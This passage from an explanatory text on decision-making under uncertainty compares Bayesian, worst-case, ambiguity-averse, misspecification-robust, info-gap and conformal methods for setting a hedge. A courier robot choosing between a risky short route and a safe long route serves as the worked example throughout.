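Most of the cautious rules lower the courier's expected value by about 1 per trip, so anyone who recommends them needs a reason to accept that loss. Many Bayesians think no such reason exists once the planner has the right utilities and the right prior. Their opponents reply that a planner often has no good grounds for any particular prior, or that every model it considers is wrong.

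### Caution in the utilities and the prior

The Bayesian case starts from axioms about consistent choice. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, present a version by Anscombe and Aumann, in which every option yields a lottery over prizes in each possible state of the world. It has five axioms:

1. The planner can rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive.
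2. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, the planner ranks it at least as high.
3. If the planner prefers f to g, it also prefers a lottery between f and h to the same lottery between g and h.
4. If it prefers f to g and g to h, some lottery between f and h is better than g, and some other one is worse.
5. The planner prefers at least one option to another.

A planner obeys all five axioms exactly when it maximises the expected value of some utility function u under some probability distribution P, and its choices determine P uniquely. Savage reached a similar conclusion in 1954 without assuming any lotteries. His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two plans give the same result when it rains, only their results in dry weather should affect the choice between them.

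The axioms don't say which utility function u or probability distribution P to use, so a planner can build caution into both. Suppose the courier's engineers think there is a 10% chance that winter ice, which the summer records couldn't show, raises the crash rate to 0.02. If the rate is otherwise 0.001, the mean crash rate becomes 0.0029 and the short route is worth 7.1. The robot then takes the long route without giving up any expected value.

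A single trip has only two outcomes, so no utility function over those outcomes can make the spread of the crash rate matter. If the engineers count a crash as a loss of 2,500 instead of 1,000, because it also harms the firm's reputation, the short route is worth 7.5 at both the settled depot and the drain-cover depot. Both robots then take the long route, although only the drain-cover depot has an uncertain crash rate.

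The spread matters when many robots share one unknown rate and the utility is concave, meaning each further loss lowers utility more than the one before. Suppose each depot again sends out 1,000 robots on the same morning, but a third crash now forces the firm to borrow rather than bankrupting it. Borrowing adds 5,000 to the cost of each crash after the second. Sending the whole fleet down the long route is worth 8,000.

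| | Settled depot | Drain-cover depot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit on the short route, before borrowing | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Expected number of crashes after the second | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Expected profit after borrowing | 8,480 | 7,260 |
| Best number of robots to send down the short route | about 820 | about 330 |

If the firm has to send all the robots the same way, it should use the short route at the settled depot and the long route at the drain-cover depot. If it can split the fleet, it should keep adding robots to the short route until the expected borrowing cost of one more robot equals the gain from adding it.

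The difference between the depots comes entirely from the shared error. If every robot at the drain-cover depot had its own route, with an independent 40% chance of a loose cover, crashes there would follow the same distribution as at the settled depot.

When the drain-cover depot sends its whole fleet down the long route, it gives up 1,000 in expected profit before borrowing, but no expected utility, so a Bayesian wouldn't call this a hedge. On this argument, a planner should not hedge beyond the Bayesian average, provided that its utilities include the real cost of clustered losses and its prior includes the possibility of ice.

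### What the worst case implies about beliefs

In any single decision, the worst-case rule picks a plan that some Bayesian could also pick. Suppose there are finitely many policies and models, and the planner may choose between policies at random. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then gives

max over π of min over T in U of V_T(π) = min over b of max over π of Σ b(T) · V_T(π),

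where b is a prior over the models in U. The prior that achieves the minimum on the right is called the least favourable prior, because even a planner that knows it can't expect to do well. The worst-case policy is one of the best policies on average under that prior.

The same holds for the courier, whose crash rate can be anything from 0 to 0.003. If the prior mean is m, the best available average is the larger of 10 − 1,000m and 8, which reaches its minimum of 8 when m is 0.002 or more. A robot that takes the long route because of the worst case is therefore acting like a Bayesian whose mean crash rate is at least 0.002, twice the posterior mean. An auditor can ask the engineers whether they would defend that figure, and if they would, it belongs in the prior.

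But the least favourable prior changes with the decision. Suppose that, on a day with no deliveries, someone offers the same planner a bet that costs 1.5 and pays 1,000 if the next robot on the short route crashes. The worst case for this bet is a crash rate of zero, so the planner refuses it. A Bayesian would refuse the bet only if their mean estimate of the crash rate were at most 0.0015, and would take the long route only if it were at least 0.002, so no single prior fits both of the planner's choices.

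### Ellsberg's urn

Many people make choices with the same structure, and some decision theorists defend those choices. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), which appeared in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, uses a version of Ellsberg's experiment with 120 balls in an urn. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and the four bets pay as follows.

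| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| f₃ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| f₄ | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person may prefer a bet with a known 1/3 chance of winning to one with an unknown chance, and also prefer a bet with a known 2/3 chance to another with an unknown chance. This preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

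No probability distribution P can produce both choices. Preferring f₁ to f₂ requires P(black) > P(red). Preferring f₄ to f₃ requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(red) > P(black). The choices also break the sure-thing principle, since f₃ and f₄ are f₁ and f₂ with the payoff for yellow raised from 0 to 10.

A Bayesian can reply that the unknown mix is harmless, because a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on red and yellow has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mix. Gilboa and Marinacci describe this trick for Ellsberg's experiment with two urns, but they point out that most real problems lack the symmetry it needs. For example, in May 2010 they entered one man's medical details into five online heart disease risk calculators and got answers from 25% to 53%, which a coin toss can't turn into a known probability.

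In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend hedging with the example of a health official deciding whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, when nobody knows either probability. The official could satisfy all of Savage's axioms by picking an arbitrary prior, but they argue that it would be irrational to base such a serious decision on an arbitrary number. They suggest either keeping to a default option or planning for the worst case. They concede that the worst-case rule breaks an axiom that looks "eminently rational", and conclude that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

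The courier example shows when this argument applies. After 300 clean trips, a prior of one pseudo-count for each outcome gives a mean crash rate of 0.0033, while half a pseudo-count gives 0.0017. The short route is worth 6.7 under the first prior and 8.3 under the second, so an arbitrary choice of prior decides the route. After 1,000 clean trips, the short route is better under both priors, so the choice of prior no longer matters. On this argument, a planner may hedge when reasonable priors disagree, but the argument doesn't determine by how much.

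### Two models of ambiguity aversion

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, which values an option f at

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is a set of probability distributions. This is the worst-case rule again. For the urn, C contains every distribution with P(black) = 1/3, so f₁ is worth 3.3, f₂ nothing, f₃ 3.3 and f₄ 6.7, which reproduces Ellsberg's choices.

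The strength of the preference depends on how the planner chooses the set C. If C allows P(red) to be anything from 0 to 2/3, the planner values f₁ at 3.3 more than f₂. If C allows only 0.30 to 0.37, the difference is 0.3. Both sets produce Ellsberg's pattern and satisfy the axioms. The courier's engineers have a similar problem, because one way of building their set allowed a crash rate of 0.3% and another allowed 4.7%. The axioms don't determine which set they should use.

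Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a probability distribution μ over the possible models and value an option at

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

The inner average is the option's expected utility if model π is true, and the outer average is taken over the models. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as the posterior average. If φ is concave, differences in the option's expected utility across models lower its value.

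Take φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion. At the drain-cover depot, the short route is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 7.5 with probability 0.4. It is therefore as good as a certain payoff of

10 − (1/α) · ln(0.6 + 0.4·e^(2.5α)).

This is close to 9 when α is very small, 8.3 when α is 1, and 8.0 when α is 1.8, the point at which the robot switches to the long route. As α grows, the figure approaches 7.5, the value in the worse model. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion. At the settled depot, the short route is worth 9 for every α because there is only one model.

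The smooth model represents the planner's beliefs (μ) separately from its attitude to ambiguity (φ), so an auditor can check μ against data. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from axioms and study the case in which the planner believes that enough data would reveal the true model. The courier fits this case because enough trips would reveal its crash rate. But no number of trips would reveal the right α, which the theory treats as a matter of taste, so this argument too allows a hedge but does not determine its size.

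In a very large fleet, chance nearly averages out, so the profit per trip is close to either 10 or 7.5. A Bayesian whose utility for that profit has the shape of φ would choose the same route as an operator using the smooth model. Ambiguity aversion therefore adds something new mainly for single trips and small fleets. An operator who applies both a concave utility for the fleet's profit and a concave φ may be counting the shared error twice.

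### Reversed plans and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only until the planner has to act more than once. Suppose a planner using maxmin has chosen f₄, the bet on red or yellow, and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. It can keep its bet on red or switch to black. If it updates each distribution in C by Bayes' rule, the probability of black now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of red between 0 and 2/3. Black has the better worst case, so the planner switches.

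The planner has ended with f₃, which it rejected at the start. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. If f₄ came with a small fee and f₃ was free, the planner is worse off in every state than if it had taken f₃ at the start.

A planner that foresees the switch can prevent it by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow, even if the information is free. For a robot, this could mean switching off a working sensor.

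The planner could also stick to its first plan whatever it learns, but then money it has already spent affects its choices. Suppose it starts with no payoff on yellow and can pay 3 to win 10 if the ball is yellow. Paying and planning to bet on red has a worst case of 3.7, compared with 3.3 for betting on black without paying, so the planner pays. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on red. Had the price been 4, it would have kept its money and bet on black, even though its information and the remaining bets would have been the same.

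In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these are acceptable trade-offs. A planner can have any two of three things: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and the ability to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. He agrees that a planner that fails to foresee its own switch is irrational, because it can end up worse off in every state. But he argues that information keeps its positive value under ambiguity, and that a planner refuses it only as a way to commit itself to a plan.

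This reply works well for a robot whose operator can fix its policy before it sets out. The robot can then leave its sensor on, although its later choices may depend on losses it has already incurred. The reply is less useful for a planner that replans after every observation, because nothing commits it to its first plan.

Another solution, from Epstein and Schneider, is to require a rectangular set. To make the urn's set rectangular, the planner must combine any probability of "not yellow" in C with any updated probability of black. The probability of black then ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though the planner knows it is 1/3. The worst case for f₄ falls from 6.7 to 0, so the planner prefers f₃ from the start and never reverses. It becomes consistent by ignoring its knowledge that 40 balls are black, much as the box-moving robot ignored the fact that both steps used the same floor. Robust value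 iteration avoids reversals in the same way. Here the argument does affect the size of the hedge, because consistency can require a larger set than the evidence supports.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that ambiguity aversion doesn't make Ellsberg's choices rational. He argues that a rational planner should aim for robustness instead, and that robust choices may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions because they depend on context. The courier that used minimax regret made such a choice when it changed its route because of an inspection contract it never took. The two sides disagree about whether this dependence on context is acceptable.

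Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain this as a habit people carry over from situations where someone else can change the odds. Someone offering a bet on a horse or selling a used car may know more than the other party, so suspicion makes sense. For dealing with an opponent, Al-Najjar and Weinstein recommend game theory. This suggests using a worst-case rule when an opponent can respond to the planner's choice. If thieves watch the courier's routes and pick the least protected one, the worst case is a fair prediction. A drain cover doesn't respond to the robot's choice, so the robot should take the cover's probability into account.

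### When every model is wrong

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that the true model is among those the planner considers. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. Their planner has a set Q of models with some scientific or practical motivation, and fears that none of them is correct. It therefore also considers every other distribution p, with a penalty that grows with the distance from Q:

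V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

R is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small λ penalises distance from Q only lightly, so it represents more fear of misspecification. When Q contains a single model, the rule is the penalised worst case that Hansen and Sargent developed from control theory. When λ is infinite, the rule ignores every p outside Q and reduces to maxmin over Q.

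For a single model, the worst p multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(−u/λ), which raises the probability of bad outcomes most. If the model gives the courier a crash rate of q, the short route is worth

10 − λ · ln(1 + q·(e^(1,000/λ) − 1)).

With q = 0.001 and λ = 1,000, the worst crash rate is 0.0027. The route is worth 7.3 at that rate, and the penalty adds 1.0, for a total of 8.3. The table gives the value at the settled depot, where Q contains only the rate 0.001, and at the drain-cover depot, where Q contains the rates 0 and 0.0025.

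| λ | Settled depot | Drain-cover depot |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 6.8 | 2.1 |

The settled robot switches to the long route when λ falls below about 800, even though its engineers have no doubt about the crash rate within their model. A Bayesian with the concave utility −e^(−u/λ) would rank the robot's options the same way, so we can't tell from the robot's choices whether it is hedging against a wrong model or is averse to risk.

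Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues justify the rule in two steps. In the first, the planner ranks f above g only if f has the higher penalised value for every model in Q. This leaves many pairs unranked, so in the second step the planner cautiously compares options by their lowest penalised value across Q. Averaging the penalised values over Q would also be consistent with the first step, so the caution across models is an extra assumption that the planner may make but doesn't have to.

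The penalty also fails to protect against outcomes that the model leaves out, such as theft, though it can protect against a wrong probability. Relative entropy is infinite whenever p gives some probability to an outcome that q rules out, so the rule ignores every such p. If the courier's nominal crash rate is zero, the short route stays at 10 for every λ. A missing outcome can be a serious error, and the statistician George Box, whom Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues quote, warned against being "concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad".

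Misspecification still gives a better reason than ambiguity about a parameter to keep hedging after data have accumulated. More summer trips would remove most of the disagreement between priors but provide no information about ice, so the engineers would have no reason to hedge less by raising λ. But to choose λ, they need some idea of how wrong the model could be. For instance, λ has to be about 330 for the worst crash rate to reach the 0.02 they feared for winter. And if they can name the ice and give it a probability, a Bayesian will tell them to include it in the prior instead of hedging against it with λ.

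Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is an attempt at a learning theory for planners that can't describe the whole world correctly. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of distributions that fixes some facts, such as "there are no crashes on dry days", and leaves the rest open. The planner judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. The theory aims to guarantee that, if such a partial hypothesis is true, the planner will learn to do about as well as the best payoff it could guarantee under that hypothesis. The update rule also tracks payoffs in situations that didn't arise, which prevents the reversals in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples.

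The size of the hedge then depends on what the hypothesis leaves unspecified. A courier that had learned only that there are no crashes on dry days would take the short route on a dry morning. On an icy morning, it would assume that the short route was certain to end in a crash and would take the long route, even if the true risk were tiny.

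## Setting the size of the hedge

The arguments for hedging mostly don't determine how large the hedge should be, and engineers often choose its size by convention. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) gives 95% confidence as a typical choice. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) calls such levels "open loop" because people choose them without looking at the data or the payoffs.

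The courier robot's route depends on which confidence level is chosen by convention. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the flat-prior posterior gives an 86.5% probability that the crash rate is below the break-even rate of 0.002. Under the percentile rule, a robot that requires 80% confidence takes the short route, while one that requires 90% takes the long route and gives up 1 per trip. An engineer who picks 90% because it is a round number accepts that loss without checking whether the protection is worth it.

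### A radius from a confidence level

One common method starts with the chance of error that the operator will accept and calculates the radius from the data. Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Which Directions Matter?*, give a version for a planner with a record of past prediction errors. The planner scores each error by its size and sets the radius at a high quantile of the scores:

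radius = the (1 − α + η) quantile, where η = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2m ).

Here α is the accepted chance that the next error exceeds the radius, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee itself fails. The record contains m errors, and K is the number of candidate sets the engineers chose from. The correction η allows for chance variation in the record.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 records of how far it stopped from the predicted point, and α and δ are both 0.05. If the engineers fixed the shape of the set in advance, K is 1 and η is 0.043. The radius is then the 99.3% quantile, which is the eighth-largest error. Without the correction, it would be the 51st-largest. The formula works only if η is no larger than α, which requires at least 738 recorded errors. If an algorithm chooses up to five of 100 directions of error, K is about 79 million and the minimum rises to about 4,400.

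Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues also suggest picking the directions with one part of the data and setting the radius with another. This removes the correction, but the guarantee then holds only on average over calibration samples.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) studies planning over many steps when the distribution of some disturbance, such as wind, is unknown. If the planner considers every distribution within a suitable radius of the observed one, the worst-case cost it computes is very likely to be an upper limit on the true expected cost of its policy. The nominal model's predicted cost has no such guarantee. In one problem Ramani constructs, no sample size is large enough to make that prediction an upper limit with confidence above a certain level.

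These guarantees apply to new cases that come from the same source as the data. When conditions change, Ramani's bound on the loss has two parts. One typically shrinks as data accumulate, and the other reflects the mismatch between old and new conditions, as when the courier has summer records but faces winter ice.

### Covering more than the decision needs

Engineers often choose a radius large enough for the set to contain the whole true distribution. As Petrik and Russell's small sets showed, a planner can get a valid limit on a plan's value with less. An approximation in Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, shows how much less. If the radius r is small and measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

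worst-case value ≈ average − √(2r · variance).

The standard error of an average over n trips is √(variance / n), so the set deducts √(2rn) standard errors. If a route has averaged 9 per trip over 1,000 trips, with a standard deviation of 2, its standard error is 0.063. The table shows what different aims require at 95% confidence.

| Aim of the radius | Standard errors deducted | Worst-case value |
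|---|---|---|
| Limit the average value of this one plan | 1.6 | 8.90 |
| Contain the true distribution over 11 outcomes | 4.3 | 8.73 |
| Contain the true distribution over 101 outcomes | 11.2 | 8.29 |

If the alternative is a guaranteed 8.5, the largest set makes the planner reject the route, even though the evidence for the route is strong. To contain the whole distribution, the set must allow for errors in 100 probabilities at once, and in the worst case all of those errors hurt the plan.

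The smaller radius can leave too little margin. A planner that compares many plans needs a somewhat larger one, because the plan that scores best tends to have a lucky record (the optimizer's curse). The approximation also bases its deduction on the variance in the data. The courier's clean record has no variance, so the deduction is zero and the short route stays at 10.

### Tracing performance against protection

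An operator can calculate how much each level of hedging reduces performance, rather than fixing a level in advance. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, do this by limiting how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. They call this limit, Γ, the budget of uncertainty.

Take a delivery round with 100 legs of 10 minutes each, where each leg may run up to a minute over or under. Full protection adds 100 minutes to the schedule. A budget of Γ adds Γ minutes. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of overrunning the schedule is at most

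e^(−Γ² / 2n), where n is the number of legs.

With Γ = 30, this is 1.1%, so 30 extra minutes give nearly the same protection as 100.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the idea on a packing problem with 200 items, where each item's weight could be off by 10% and the total had to stay under a limit. Full protection reduced the value of the packed items by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 reduced it by 1.5% and kept the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.6%.

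A shared cause can undo these savings, as with the "lightning does not strike twice" sets. If a headwind adds a minute to every leg on half of all days, a 30-minute allowance fails half the time, although the formula still gives a failure rate of 1.1%.

Gotoh and colleagues explain why the first bit of robustness can be especially cheap. Their method is a penalised worst case, like the one for misspecified models, centred on the observed distribution. If the amount of robustness θ is small, the planner in effect maximises

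average reward − (θ/2) · variance.

Suppose a robot driving at speed x gets a reward with an average of 10 − 5(x − 1)² and a variance of 4x². The average reward is highest at a speed of 1.

| θ | Chosen speed | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.13 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 3.61 |
| 0.28 | 0.90 | 9.95 | 3.24 |
| 0.63 | 0.80 | 9.80 | 2.56 |
| 1.67 | 0.60 | 9.20 | 1.44 |

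Slowing down by 5% cuts the variance by 10% and lowers the average reward by about 0.1%. The average reward peaks at x = 1, where its slope is zero, so a small slowdown barely lowers it. The variance has a nonzero slope there, so the same slowdown reduces it by a larger percentage. Gotoh and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth, concave rewards, the variance falls roughly in proportion to θ, while the lost average reward grows with θ².

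The same pattern appeared in two examples. For a portfolio of ten assets with only 50 months of data, robustness cut the estimated variance by 42% and reduced expected utility by 0.07%. For a model that classifies breast tumours, robustness cut the variance by 33% and improved the average score by 1.1%. In the portfolio example, the usual 90% to 99% confidence levels gave solutions at the conservative end of the curve.

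Gotoh and colleagues draw such a curve using the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by sampling the original with replacement. The planner solves the problem at each value of θ on each new dataset, and the operator plots the mean reward against its variance. They argue that picking the θ with the best mean isn't enough. In the portfolio example that value is zero, so the operator would miss the 42% reduction.

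Whether the reduction in variance is worthwhile depends on the operator's aims. The variance in these examples includes ordinary bad luck as well as sensitivity to a wrong model, and a planner that maximises expected value has no reason to give up reward to reduce bad luck. The result also doesn't help the courier choose between two routes. Average reward falls in a straight line as a fleet moves trips to the long route, with no flat peak where a small hedge would lose very little. Moving 1% of the trips therefore loses 1% of the reward that moving all of them would lose.

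### When robustness can't improve the average

Lam's theorem limits what a small hedge can achieve. In a smooth problem with plenty of data, a robust method whose radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate cannot have lower average regret than empirical optimisation, which treats the observed distribution as the true one. The same is true of the average of any non-decreasing convex function of regret, such as its square.

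The robot's speed shows why. Suppose the robot estimates the best speed with an error e that averages zero, then slows down by a further b for safety. Its regret is 5(e − b)², and the average is

5 · (variance of e + b²),

because the term containing e · b averages zero. If e has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average regret is 0.05 without the slowdown and 0.10 with a slowdown of 0.1. The deliberate bias adds to the regret from estimation error and can't cancel it, because the robot doesn't know in which direction its estimate is wrong.

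Gotoh and colleagues' result is consistent with Lam's. Lam measures regret in average reward, while Gotoh and colleagues also count the spread of rewards. In both analyses a small hedge slightly lowers the average reward, and Gotoh and colleagues find that it greatly reduces the spread. An operator who cares only about the average should therefore not hedge in Lam's setting, but one who also cares about the spread may be able to reduce it a lot for a small loss in average reward. The 1.1% improvement in the tumour example doesn't contradict Lam's result either, since Gotoh and colleagues show that such gains disappear as the data grow. Lam also proves that maximising the posterior average performs as well as empirical optimisation in the limit, which supports the Bayesian approach when data are plentiful.

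Lam's theorem requires a sample that is large relative to the number of decision variables, data from the distribution the planner will face, and a solution that changes smoothly with the data. The courier's problem meets none of these conditions well. With a true crash rate of 0.001, 1,000 trips produce one crash on average, and often none. One crash would lower the empirical planner's estimate from 10 to 9, and two would make it equal to the long route's. With 100,000 trips and about 100 crashes, empirical optimisation would be sensible if the weather stayed the same.

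### Starting from an acceptable result

An operator who struggles to choose a confidence level may find it easier to say what result would be good enough. Robust satisficing sets that result as a requirement and picks the plan that can withstand the largest model error and still meet it. The term comes from Herbert Simon's word "satisficing", which means aiming for an adequate result instead of the best one.

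Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is a well-known version. In his lecture *The optimizer’s curse*, from December 2024, he defines the robustness of a single option as

robustness = (estimated value − required value) / error scale,

or zero if this is negative. A robustness of 2 means that the estimate can be too high by twice the error scale before the plan falls short. The robustness is always zero if the requirement equals the estimate, so an operator who demands the predicted result has no protection against error.

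In the discussion of shrinkage, plan A had a raw success estimate of 0.80 with an error scale of 0.10, and plan B had an estimate of 0.76 with an error scale of 0.02.

| Required success probability | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.76 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A has the better estimate, but B is more robust for any requirement below 0.75. Ben-Haim calls this change in ranking a preference reversal.

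He also claims that, under fairly general conditions, the most robust plan is also the most likely to meet the requirement. If so, the planner could maximise its chance of success without knowing any distributions. This works if the errors in the two plans' estimates, each divided by its error scale, follow the same distribution. But it can fail if the planner has relevant prior information. Under the earlier prior (mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.05), B has a 33% chance of reaching 0.76 and A only 19%, although A is rated more robust. The planner should therefore correct its estimates before comparing robustness.

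The robot's choice of route also depends heavily on the requirement the operator sets. Suppose the robot must earn at least 7.5 per trip. The short route meets this only if the crash rate is at most 0.0025, while the long route always earns 8. The robot therefore takes the long route, even after a million clean trips, when the hedge would be nearly 2 per trip. If the requirement is 8.5, the long route never earns enough, so the robot takes the short one.

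Moshe Sniedovich, one of the theory's main critics, objects that info-gap searches only around the estimate, even though its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be far from the truth. Suppose a robot estimates a floor's grip at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plan C works only if the true grip is between 0.40 and 0.60. Plan D works unless the true grip is between 0.55 and 0.57. C tolerates an error of 0.10 and D only 0.05, so a planner using info-gap picks C, although D works over 98% of the scale. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a form of worst-case analysis, which Ben-Haim denies.

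The reply is that the estimate is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Ben-Haim also notes that the worst case over every possibility can be unboundedly bad and so give no guidance. Which side is right about the floor depends on how good the estimate is. If past grip estimates were usually within 0.03 of the truth, C is a good choice. If they were often wrong by 0.30, the operator should examine the whole scale and will probably prefer D. The operator therefore needs to know the size of past errors to interpret a robustness figure.

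### Measuring the trade-off on held-out data

Zhou and Zhu's method lets an operator estimate the protection and cost of each level from cases that the planner hasn't used. In their setting, the uncertainty set contains possible outcomes, such as delivery times, and the planner chooses the best decision for the worst outcome in the set. For each held-out case, the operator records two things:

- **Miscoverage** is 1 if the actual outcome fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside.
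- **Regret** is the extra cost compared with the best decision for the outcome that actually occurred.

This regret is stricter than regret about the model, because the comparison is with someone who knows how chance will turn out.

The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent cases from one source are exchangeable, but records from a changing market, or of summer trips followed by winter ones, usually aren't.

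If the held-out cases and the next case are exchangeable, the next case has the same expected loss as any of the others. The operator doesn't know the next loss, so the method assumes that it will be the largest possible one, B:

bound = (n · average loss + B) / (n + 1).

For miscoverage, B is 1. With 99 calibration cases and an average miscoverage of 4%, the bound is (99 × 0.04 + 1) / 100 = 4.96%. (An actual count would be a whole number, and four misses would give exactly 5%.)

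The method works for any loss with a known maximum. On the short route, the courier's regret is zero unless it crashes. In a crash it loses 990 when it could have earned 8, so its regret is 998. After 1,000 clean trips, the bound is 998 / 1,001, or about 1.0 per trip. On the long route, the regret is 2 whenever the short route would have been safe, so the bound is 2. The courier picks the route with the smaller bound, which is the short one, and it would already do so after about 500 clean trips. The posterior average with a flat prior switches at the same point, although this method uses no prior.

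The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets, so miscoverage with any one set may be higher. For independent cases, Zhou and Zhu give an extra margin that makes the bound hold for a single set with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, 99 cases require an extra 16.5 percentage points, which raises the miscoverage bound from about 5% to 21.5%. With 9,999 cases and the same average miscoverage, the bound is 5.4%. These larger figures are the relevant ones for an operator who will calibrate only once.

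Zhou and Zhu tested the method on four standard problems: linear programming, stock ordering, portfolio choice and finding the shortest path. Three common ways of setting miscoverage at 5% kept it low but led to high regret. Given the operator's preferred trade-off, the new method chose levels close to the true optimum. The problems were simulated with known distributions, so exchangeability wasn't in doubt.

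Miscoverage can also be a poor measure of harm, because it counts a delivery that arrives one minute outside the predicted range the same as a crash. Where possible, the operator should measure the loss from failures directly. The bound then depends heavily on the maximum loss B, which Zhou and Zhu sometimes replaced with the largest loss in the sample. In the courier's case, the largest loss in the sample would be zero, and so would the bound for the short route.

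### Choosing after seeing the curve

The bound is valid for a level fixed in advance. An operator who picks an attractive point after seeing the whole curve is partly selecting a lucky estimate, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. If 20 unrelated settings each have a true miscoverage of 8%, and the operator tests each on its own 99 cases, there is about an 86% chance that at least one shows a bound of 5% or less. The effect is smaller but still present when the operator tests different radii on the same cases, because their results are more similar.

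Zhou and Zhu's remedy is the same data splitting that corrects a chosen plan's estimate. The operator chooses a level from the curve for one random half of the cases and calculates that level's bound from the other half. If the operator rejects the level because of its bound and picks another, the second half is no longer independent of the choice.

Some rules for choosing the radius don't need the split. If the operator decides beforehand to use the smallest radius with at most four misses in 99 cases, the expected miscoverage is still at most 5%. The split is needed when the operator weighs regret against miscoverage after seeing both.

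A radius that changes with the situation needs the same check. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a network to predict a radius for each day's trading in 20 American shares. The predicted radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed-radius version, and the annual return was slightly lower, at 26.3% compared with 27.5%. But the predicted radius covered only about 76% of the errors, against a target of 90%.

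Guo attributes the shortfall to the method giving up coverage for better performance and a smaller radius. However, coverage was still about 75% when Guo removed either the training on decision quality or the penalty on size, so neither explains the gap by itself. The market may also have changed between the training and test periods, which would break exchangeability. The figures come from one portfolio and one test period, but they show that an operator can't assume a trained radius has the coverage it was trained for.

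### A procedure that starts from the costs

The costs of failure and of lost performance can sometimes determine the level directly. Suppose each minute of slack in a delivery schedule costs c, and each minute of lateness costs k. Another minute of slack costs c for certain and saves k if the delivery would otherwise be late. The operator should therefore add slack until

probability of being late = c / k.

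The right level is 80% if lateness is five times as bad as slack, 95% if it is 20 times as bad, and 99% if it is 100 times as bad. When the probability comes from the posterior, this level is the best choice on average, so the slack isn't a hedge.

For other decisions, an operator could work through these steps:

1. Put the cost of a failure and the cost of lost performance in the same units, and find the break-even point. For the courier this is a crash rate of 0.002. If a crash cost 2,500, it would be 0.0008.
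2. Correct the success estimates, then find the plan with the best posterior average. This is the choice with no hedge. If the problem is smooth, the data are plentiful and representative, and only the average matters, stop here.
3. Write down the reason for any further caution. Put known costs into the utilities, and hazards with a defensible probability into the prior.
4. For several levels of caution, including none, calculate the loss if the posterior is right and the gain if the feared model is right. The courier's long route loses 1 per trip if the crash rate is 0.001 and gains 1 if it is 0.003. The engineers would have to give the higher rate at least even odds to justify the hedge.
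5. Choose a level with one part of the data and measure its results on another. Check that both parts resemble the conditions of use.
6. Record how wrong the main estimate can be before the choice changes. The courier's estimated crash rate can double, from 0.001 to 0.002, before the long route becomes the better one.
7. Repeat the calculation when the data have grown substantially or conditions have changed. A margin set after 1,000 trips is probably too large after 10,000 similar ones, and may be too small on the first icy morning.

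## What caution costs and gains with learned models

We calculated the courier's hedge, about 1 per trip, from a known crash penalty and a posterior. When a planner learns its model from data, researchers can also measure the effect of caution by running the same planner with different amounts of it. Most of this evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as logs of human drivers, and can't try out actions before it goes into use.

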